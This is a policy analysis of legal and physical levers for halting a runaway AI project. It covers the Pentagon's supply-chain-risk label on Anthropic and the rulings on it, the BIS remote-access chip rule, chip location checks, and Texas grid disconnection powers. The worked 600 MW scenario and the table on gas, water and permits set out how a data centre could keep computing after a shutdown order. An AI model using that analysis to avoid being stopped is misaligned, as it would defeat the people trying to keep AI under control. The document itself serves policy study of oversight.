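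If those suppliers had obeyed, the post would have stopped the computing that the June order left running. But such a threat only works on a supplier that would rather lose Anthropic than the Pentagon, and it is much weaker against a developer that owns its chips. The threat also had no legal basis. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon tell a contractor not to hire a given company as a subcontractor on a national security system, but it gives no authority over the contractor's other business. Congress passed a law to impose comparable restrictions on firms that used Huawei equipment.

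The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on the Friday the posts appeared, and the personnel office blocked access to Claude immediately. The Treasury followed within a week. More than 100 alarmed business customers contacted Anthropic, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

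Amazon and Google were both selling Anthropic's Fable through their clouds in June. The judge had blocked the ban by then, so these sales don't show whether the two companies would have dropped Anthropic if the ban had lasted.

The Pentagon was slower to stop using Claude. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a Wall Street Journal report that the US used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos, according to news reports cited by the district court.

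### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the two posts and the section 3252 label on 26 March. Her order did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude and left it free to change suppliers by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 label while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They sped up the case, but the Pentagon's 180 days for removing Claude ran out on about 1 September, more than three weeks before the court decided whether the ban was lawful.

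Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 did not cover the company, because the law concerns covert sabotage by an adversary and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.

The evidence for a security threat was weak. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael's main concern was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. Government lawyers backed away from Michael's claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model, which left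 them arguing that they could not trust Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sided with the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the practical uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. In early September, Michael insisted that the label still stood, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was correct about the label under section 4713, which was not part of Lin's case.

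On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, and held that this was a way to "manipulate" the product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation, reasoning that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and acted only when the company refused the contract term.

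Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in a list. Otherwise, the government could label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing terms it disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

Henderson's reading fits the list better, though the majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" in this law and "an adversary" in the other. The majority's account of the motive is harder to accept. In the California case, government lawyers wrote that they feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had signed. Katsas was judging only the section 4713 label, but Hegseth issued both labels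 on the same day over the same dispute.

Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company accuses the majority of turning a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

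### Using such a ban in an emergency

Hegseth went from ultimatum to ban in three days, which is fast enough to be useful against a runaway project, but he did so partly by skipping steps. Lin found that he had not seriously considered milder measures, and that the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence.

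As with the June letter, a weak legal basis might not matter in a short emergency if the supplier obeyed at once. But Amazon would have had to cut off one of its largest customers because of a social media post, and it could reasonably have waited for a judge to rule.

The Pentagon's six-month phase-out suggests that a government that relies on a model in wartime will be slow to switch it off, even after calling it a security risk. An order to the developer would not be enough, because Anthropic cannot shut down the copies on Pentagon systems. The department and its contractors would have to do it.

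Hegseth also used these powers against a company for keeping a safety limit. He could have bought from another supplier instead, which Amodei had offered to make easy. That would have met the reasonable concern that an army shouldn't depend on a supplier that might refuse it service. OpenAI announced its own classified contract the day after the ban. It says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Endrias and Rozenshtein cautioned that the contract language OpenAI first published might amount to little more than "all lawful use". If OpenAI's limits are real, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for terms it accepted from a rival.

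The dispute could make a later safety order harder to enforce. A developer that has seen officials use a security label to win a contract dispute has some reason to distrust the order and fight it in court when it might otherwise have complied.

Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the D.C. Circuit's reading any of them could receive the supply-chain-risk label. A labeled developer would lose government business but could go on training models and buying chips. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The next day Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, in remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

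## Controls on chips and rented computing, 2021 to 2026

Lutnick's letter and Hegseth's label each singled out one company, and officials produced both within days. For advanced chips, the US government has instead tried since 2021 to write a general rule requiring suppliers to know who uses computing power and to turn some users away. BIS put such a rule into force on 19 November 2026. It covers data centres outside the United States that rent computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It does not cover data centres in the United States, such as New Carlisle.

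### Four attempts before the 2026 rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order was aimed at foreign hackers, who were hard to trace because they launched attacks from servers rented from American cloud companies. Trump gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose a know-your-customer rule requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department would also be able to bar or restrict accounts held by particular foreigners or in particular countries.

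The Commerce Department took three years to propose the cloud rule that Trump's 2021 order called for, and by then the rule's purpose had widened. BIS had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later President Biden told the department to add AI training to the planned rule. The version proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment and internet address, and to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office a year later, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day he returned. Trump's 2021 order stayed in place, but it put no duty on cloud companies without a final rule.

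BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out five days before Biden left office and controlled the chips themselves. It sorted countries into tiers and limited how much computing power many of them could import, though a customer could still buy roughly 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS had no replacement ready for eighteen months, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares to throwing out a working toaster before buying another. Without the rule's control on weights, a government that wanted to keep a model's weights in the country would again need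 a letter like Lutnick's.

Congress has also tried to regulate remote access to chips. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in 2024 and then stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving BIS such broad power over remote access. But IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the House will have to start again.

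### How Chinese developers kept their access

American chips kept reaching Chinese developers throughout this period, partly through smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would amount to about a sixth of the compute at New Carlisle. The estimate is two years old, and its very wide range reflects how hard it is for anyone outside the trade to count smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (2026) reports that B300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses, though it is unclear how they got there.

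Renting chips was easier, and until 2026 it looked legal. In October 2023, BIS barred sending advanced chips to any country "for an entity" based in China, and in May 2026 it confirmed that this includes Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (Crowell, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*, 2026). But the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Demand for chips fell in China and rose among its neighbours, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers, according to National Law Review. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model for their employer on about 300 rented servers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls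 rented cloud access "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls.

These examples don't show how much computing is rented in total, because rental contracts are private. Import figures are a poor substitute, since some of the chips Malaysia imports serve Malaysian or American customers and others may be sent on to China.

The US government also loosened its ban in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against granting licences with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, which has the same regulatory rating as the H100. A seller may send China up to half as many units of a product as it sells for use in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

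The controls have clearly had an effect, since Chinese companies would not otherwise bother to train models in Malaysia. But they have only added cost and delay, and a developer with enough money has been able to get around them. For a state that might one day want to stop a project, renting is less bad than smuggling, because the owner of rented chips can cut off the customer, while smuggled chips are held by somebody who has already broken the law to get them.

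### How the November 2026 rule works

A 2026 BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that the data centre gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. A covered company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The requirement also applies to servers containing the chips and to related software and technology.

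TPP, or total processing performance, is the US government's measure of a chip's computing power. It is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing 12 million by that gives roughly 758 chips. National Law Review worked out the equivalents for other hardware:

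| Hardware | TPP per unit (approx.) | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold of 758 H100s is low, at less than half of what one customer could have bought each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule and about a thousandth of the compute at New Carlisle. A cluster of that size draws around one megawatt, while BIS had told exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. If the 300 servers in Malaysia each held the usual eight H100-class chips, their combined compute would have been about three times the threshold.

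A cluster of 758 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with the same TPP, is still enough for serious work. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which would take about five months on 758 of them. A run of that size would not produce a frontier model in 2026.

Suppose an operator in Osaka orders ten GB300 racks from an American server maker. The seller must find out who the operator's customers are and whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls them. If a developer from Shenzhen will rent four of the racks, the total is 15.6 million TPP and the seller needs a licence. BIS decides such applications case by case and allows no standing exceptions. If the developer will rent three, the total is 11.7 million, which is below the threshold, and the seller can ship. Jones Day's *United States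 Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the seller must then warn the operator that the operator will need BIS's permission if it later crosses the threshold.

If the operator refuses to say who its customers are, or is unable to, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. This is probably the rule's most effective part, because sellers, who could previously gain from not asking, can now lose a sale if the question goes unanswered.

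The duty continues after delivery. If the Shenzhen developer asks for a fourth rack a year later, nobody sells or moves a chip, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, and the operator needs its own licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule this way. An operator with an American parent is not exempt from this part of the rule.

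BIS adds up the computing power that covered companies can use across "linked data centers", and a digital connection is enough to link them, so splitting the racks between Osaka and Tokyo would not help either if the two sites share work over a network. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the count also includes power that someone outside the covered countries, such as a Singaporean firm, rents to train a model for a covered company.

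There still seems to be a gap. The Shenzhen developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, and going by law firms' descriptions of the wording, none of the ten would cross the threshold. Chips that train one large model together have to exchange results constantly, so scattered rentals would work poorly for training but would be fine for inference.

BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt as long as their suppliers send BIS a monthly report listing each shipment's product, quantity, total processing performance, destination and parties. The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement for preapproved companies. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter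 chip controls.

Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Computing used only for systems that rank or recommend products and content, such as an online shop's suggestions, is exempt if the exporter reports it to BIS.

### Whether BIS has the authority

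BIS had told companies for years that it did not regulate rented computing. BIS (2009) advised a company that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". On that reasoning, only the customer could be the exporter. ExportLawBlog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found this at odds with the usual way of thinking about exports. A second BIS opinion, in January 2011, concluded that a cloud provider did not need a licence for foreign staff to administer its servers. In 2014 BIS extended the 2009 reasoning to customers who use software in the cloud without downloading it.

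The rule's defenders can answer that those opinions were about a service, while the new rule is about chips. Export law has long let BIS control both where goods go and how they are used abroad, and it counts a change in their use as a transfer. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old position considerably without entirely overturning it.

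This answer works well for new shipments, where a seller sends goods abroad knowing what they are for. It is weaker for the operator in Osaka, which bought its chips lawfully and needs a licence only because a customer wants to rent another rack. The change there is in who receives a service. WilmerHale also notes that BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access.

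BIS has an even weaker case for its new claim that the 2023 rule already barred sending chips to a data centre where a covered company would use more than half of the computing power. It wants companies that made such shipments to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "significant but contestable". Nvidia seems to take them seriously. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia told data-centre operators in November that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies.

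Officials do not seem to have agreed on the rule. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, neither of which runs export controls. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale takes BIS's wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

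A foreign operator could challenge the rule in court, but it would also want to buy Nvidia's next chips, and those sales depend on BIS.

### Chips that report where they are

These controls all depend on paperwork, which smugglers can forge, so some researchers and members of Congress want a way to locate the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some means of location verification before export.

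The method researchers most often propose for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. Each chip holds a secret key. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds has made a round trip of at most 3,000 km and must come from within 1,500 km. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out mainland China. Signals travel more slowly through cables and take detours, so a chip can look farther away than it is but never closer. To cheat, someone would have to extract the key and put it on another machine in Malaysia.

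Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Proposals to make it compulsory have met resistance, partly because foreign buyers fear back doors. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chip, and in response Nvidia publicly rejected any built-in way to switch chips off remotely.

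Location checks would help against smuggling, particularly if BIS treated a chip that stopped responding as missing. They would not prevent renting, because a chip in Malaysia rented to a developer in Beijing would correctly report that it was in Malaysia. They also would not stop a chip from running, which would require the kind of off switch that Nvidia rejects. Against a runaway project, they would mostly help officials locate large numbers of chips, which is useful because the best public database covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

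### A runaway project at home and one abroad

From Trump's order of 2021 to the rule of November 2026 took five years and ten months. Even that flatters the government, because the duty in the original order, that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, is not what came into force. For each attempt, what officials would learn is different from what they could stop:

| Attempt | What officials would learn | What they could stop | Outcome by late November 2026 |
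|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13984 (2021) and the cloud rule proposed in 2024 | Who the foreign customers of American clouds are, and which of them train large models | Accounts of particular foreigners or countries | Proposal unfinished when Biden left office |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Who is building large clusters abroad | Chip exports above the limits; exports of some weights | Never enforced; formally rescinded |
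| Remote Access Security Act (2024 and 2026) | Nothing by itself | Remote use of controlled chips by foreigners | Passed by the House only |
| BIS rule (2026) | Which foreign data centres serve covered companies, and on what scale | New chip shipments to them; unlicensed service above the threshold | In force; existing services have until February 2027 |
| Location checks | Where each chip is | Nothing by itself | Proposed |

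If an AI project ran out of control at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, these controls would be almost useless. Section 744.24 covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply to chips delivered to Indiana. Amazon needs no licence under the rule to give Anthropic more chips, and it does not have to give BIS any record of what Anthropic does with them. The cloud rule proposed in 2024 would have covered American sites, but only for their foreign customers.

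Biden's 2023 order told American developers to report their largest training runs and owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations. BIS proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but Trump later revoked the order on which the proposal was based. BIS now receives monthly reports on the chips that American companies ship to their own sites in Malaysia, but the November rule requires nothing similar for their sites in Indiana.

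A Chinese developer's project in a rented data centre in Malaysia would be a much better target. If the operator had applied for a licence, BIS would have the customer's name, the site and the amount of computing power on file. Somebody would still have to tell BIS that the project was dangerous, but it could then tell the operator to lock the customer out that day. Although BIS has no police in Malaysia, it can threaten to withhold next year's chips, and most operators would probably give up one customer to keep their supply.

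That threat only works on an operator that expects to need more American chips. A developer that owned its data centre and thought it was close to a decisive lead could ignore BIS and keep running. Chips already in China, smuggled or licensed, are out of reach. If a French company were training the model in France, section 744.24 would not apply, because the rule targets covered companies rather than dangerous projects. BIS would have to find another legal ground and send is-informed letters to the project's suppliers, which would stop only new chip deliveries.

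In the Malaysian case, Malaysia's own government has the most direct power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres in the country would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Officials could check those figures in person, and if an operator refused an order to shut down, they could have its electricity cut off.

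## Cutting off electricity in Texas

Texas has the same kind of leverage over data centres as Malaysia does, because the sites are on its land and state officials regulate the companies that power them. These sites include Stargate Abilene, the Oracle data centre that OpenAI uses. Most of the state has its own grid, which a non-profit company, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), operates under the supervision of the state's Public Utility Commission. A 2025 law requires utilities to be ready to disconnect large users during a power shortage. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections for large data centres, though sites already running could continue operating.

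### Who can cut the power, and when

The provision on disconnection, part of Senate Bill 6, took effect on 20 June 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2025). Travis Kavulla, a vice president of the power company NRG, told Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat of Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* gives the grid operator three ways to reduce what a data centre draws:

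| Provision | Sites covered | When it applies | What the site must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection, § 39.170(a) | Customers connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025 | During "firm load shed" | Lose grid power |
| Backup generation, § 37.0561(e) | New or expanded connections above 75 MW, with backup for at least half of demand | Around an energy emergency, after ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy | Start its generators or use less power |
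| Paid reduction, § 39.170(b) | Volunteers of at least 75 MW | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | Stay off until the emergency ends |

Firm load shed means cutting off customers who pay for uninterrupted power when there isn't enough electricity for everyone. ERCOT orders it and the utilities carry it out. The law requires each utility to have a procedure for doing this to its transmission-voltage customers, and to install any equipment needed before connecting them. The utility must confer with the customer "to the extent feasible", but it doesn't need the customer's consent.

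The statute imposes this duty on any customer that takes power at the high voltage of transmission lines, except critical gas facilities and industrial plants where an outage would be dangerous. Utility Dive gives a threshold of 75 MW, but the statute sets none in megawatts. The difference affects only smaller sites, because a site of several hundred megawatts needs transmission voltage anyway.

The starting date matters more, because it leaves out sites that were already connected. By May 2025 ERCOT had approved large users to draw 6,779 MW, more than 90% of it for data centres and cryptocurrency mines, according to a presentation by Gravois (2025), an ERCOT engineer. The first buildings at Abilene are probably also outside the duty, since OpenAI was already using them in 2025. Because ERCOT stopped approving large data centres in August 2026, the duty has so far applied mainly to those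 approved in the previous seven months. A utility can still disconnect an older site by opening the switches at the substation that feeds it, but it may have no agreed procedure for this.

The regulator has issued its rules in stages. *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026) reports that the regulator voted on 12 March 2026 to publish a draft of its connection standards for users of 75 MW or more. The rule seems to have been in force by November, because a standard contract that the regulator's staff proposed that month relies on the rule's list of required disclosures. Comments on the contract are open until 14 December, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Disconnection procedures are separate from these rules. The statute leaves them to each utility, and ERCOT checks that each utility has a procedure.

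The provision on backup generators is weaker than it looks as a way to stop computing, because a data centre can comply by switching to its own generators, which keep its chips running. This meets ERCOT's need for the site to leave the grid.

### The governor's pause

On 3 August 2026 Abbott directed the commission and ERCOT to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection before any more could go ahead. The same day, ERCOT stopped work on Batch Zero, its first joint study of large new users, and stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more final approval to draw power.

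The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) puts the queue at over 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. About 90% of it is for data centres. Much of the queue will never be built. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it excluded 373 projects totalling 302 GW from Batch Zero and put 204 projects totalling 66 GW in the top tier.

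The pause immediately held up only a small part of the queue. ERCOT (2026) told the commission on 20 August that 17 sites due by the end of the year had finished every step except the final approval. Their combined peak demand over the next five years would be 6,608 MW, or about 1.4% of the queue.

Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists as exempt data centres under construction that already had approval to connect, those that generate their own power and don't need the grid, and those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's territory. Sites between 25 and 75 MW had to answer questions but could still connect. ERCOT had counted 157 of these in April, with a combined 8,766 MW, and any one of them could have held a useful cluster.

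ERCOT resumed some of the paperwork in September, when it told utilities provisionally which projects would be in Batch Zero, but it has kept final approvals on hold. Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT must report on its audit by 10 December, and the commission is due to discuss the findings a week later.

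The pause gives developers another reason to generate their own power. After it began, Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised those in a hurry to consider ways of starting up without going through ERCOT's process. Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) explains that sites with no grid connection generally fall outside that process, though they may still have to register with the commission.

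Senate Bill 6 closes only part of this route. If a large data centre wants to share an existing power plant's connection, ERCOT has 120 days to study the plan and the commission then has 60 days to rule on it. If the commission misses its deadline, the plan goes through. The commission can require the data centre to use less power during certain events. These conditions apply only to plants that existed before September 2025, ERCOT's chief executive told legislators (Vegas 2026, *ERCOT Update*), so a developer that builds a new plant beside its new data centre avoids them.

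### A federal order to start the generators

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run and grids to share power in an emergency. Federal officials used this power in Texas as Winter Storm Fern approached, issuing an order on 24 January 2026, the same day ERCOT asked for it.

According to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), the order let ERCOT direct backup generators at data centres and other large customers to run as a last resort. ERCOT could do this shortly before or during the highest level of grid emergency, when it may also order blackouts. The order lasted until the end of 27 January. Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026) reported that generators serving a critical need, including those at defence sites, were exempt. The department estimated that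 the country had more than 35 GW of unused backup generation.

No data centre in Texas had to start its generators under the January order. Bisnow's *US lets grids tap data centers for power* reports that demand stayed below critical levels, and that sites served by PJM, the operator of the largest grid in the eastern United States, weren't asked to either. The order would have let the generators exceed the usual limits on emissions and noise, whereas Senate Bill 6 expressly doesn't authorise anyone to break emissions limits.

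The episode shows that the government can issue an emergency electricity order within a day of the grid operator's request. But this was an order to generate power, and a data centre that obeyed it would have kept running throughout the storm.

### Using these powers for another reason

Officials could not lawfully use Senate Bill 6 to stop a dangerous AI project while the grid had power to spare. The bill's disconnection duty applies during firm load shed, and ERCOT can call on backup generators only around an energy emergency. The commission's rules also require ERCOT to direct load shedding without discriminating between customers. If ERCOT told the local utility to cut off only the Abilene data center because an OpenAI system was out of control, Oracle would have a strong case against the order. Chinese authorities closed cryptocurrency mines in 2021 partly by cutting off their electricity,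 but the Texas legislature has not given ERCOT general authority to do this.

An AI system that threatened the grid itself, however, by breaking into power plants or switching hundreds of megawatts on and off without warning, would be a reliability problem. ERCOT could then act within its normal role, and the site's operator would find it hard to argue that the danger had to spread before anyone cut off its power.

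Section 202(c) defines an emergency more broadly, covering sudden increases in demand, shortages of power, fuel or water, and "other causes". Its remedies are narrower. The secretary can order the generation, delivery, interchange and transmission of electricity, but the list does not include refusing to supply a customer. A government lawyer might argue that ordering a site's power to be delivered elsewhere has the same effect, but that argument would be weak if nobody else needed the power.

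Abbott's pause went beyond reliability, since he also told officials to ask about water use, tax breaks, noise and who owned each project. At a legislative hearing on 19 August, state regulators conceded that they had no explicit authority over these topics and would rely on developers to answer voluntarily, according to Mondaq's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026). ERCOT requested and received the commission's permission to miss the deadlines for its study, but its presentation to the commission listed the halt on final approvals separately, as an "update" rather than a request.

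The pause held anyway. A developer waiting for a connection needs the goodwill of ERCOT and the commission for years, so it may prefer answering a questionnaire about noise to suing them. A customer that already has power is in a stronger legal position, because it has a contract and can show a judge exactly what it lost when the power was cut. Officials with doubtful authority are therefore more likely to succeed in delaying a new site than in closing an existing one. This may change soon, as Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, expects the commission to ask for wider powers over data centres when the legislature meets in January 2027.

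A utility is physically able to cut off a customer's electricity whatever the reason. In an emergency, a governor could call the utility and ask it to do so, and its managers would have to decide within hours whether they feared the AI system more than a lawsuit from one of their largest customers.

### A 600-megawatt site loses its connection

Suppose a Texas data centre draws 600 MW. Gas turbines on the site continuously supply 200 MW, and the grid supplies the other 400 MW. The site also has 300 MW of diesel generators with enough fuel for 48 hours, and batteries that can replace the grid supply for five minutes. These figures are made up, but the turbines' share of the load is close to that at Abilene.

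When the utility opens its switches, the batteries take over at once. Supplying 400 MW for five minutes takes about 33 megawatt-hours. Data centres already cope with sudden changes in supply, and Gravois reported that ERCOT had seen them cut their draw immediately when the grid's voltage became unstable. The turbines keep running if their controls can hold a steady frequency without the grid. Otherwise they trip, and the operator has to restart them.

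The diesel generators take over within about a minute. The site now has 500 MW, so the operator has to shut down a sixth of its load before the batteries run out. It could stop serving some customers and keep its research going. A training run that stopped could restart from its last saved copy, probably losing a few hours' work at most.

The diesel tanks are empty after two days. A large diesel generator gets roughly 14 kilowatt-hours from a gallon of fuel, so running at 300 MW for 48 hours uses about a million gallons. Continuing would require around 70 tanker trucks a day, which police could easily turn back at the gate. The operator could instead run the generators at a third of their output, which would make the same fuel last nearly a week.

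The site would then have only its turbines, which can run for as long as they have gas. They supply 200 MW, a third of the original power. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, and with Epoch's range for cooling and other overhead, that would support about 165,000 to 205,000 H100 equivalents. With 165,000 of them, a developer could complete the 2.8 million chip-hours of DeepSeek's V3 run in about 17 hours if the work divided perfectly among the chips. Disconnecting the site from the grid would therefore greatly reduce its computing capacity but still leave it able to do frontier research.

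The effect of a cutoff would depend heavily on the site's design. Some developers leave out diesel generators at training sites because a training run can pause, and a site with only batteries would lose power within minutes. A site like Colossus 2, which has enough turbines for nearly all of its load, might be barely affected.

### Gas, water and permits

A state that wanted to stop the turbines as well would have to go after what they and the chips consume. The times here are rough estimates for the example above, counted from the moment somebody carries out the order:

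| What the state stops | Who would have to act | Time until the site feels it | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel deliveries | Police at the gate | Two days, or nearly a week if the site saves fuel | Larger tanks |
| Gas supply | The pipeline company | Minutes to hours | Turbines that can also burn diesel |
| Cooling water | The city or water district | Hours to days with evaporative cooling, much longer with a closed loop | Wells, storage tanks, air cooling |
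| Air permit for the turbines | State environmental regulator, then the courts | Weeks to many months | Running without a permit during the dispute |
| Construction permits | State environmental regulator | No effect on running chips | Self-generation doesn't help; building elsewhere does |

Cutting off gas would take effect soonest because turbines burn it continuously and few sites store any. The pipeline company can close a valve without entering the data centre, and the gas left in the pipe would last a short while. The legal difficulty is much the same as with electricity. Officials restrict gas in a shortage to protect other customers, and a danger inside the data centre would not give them that reason.

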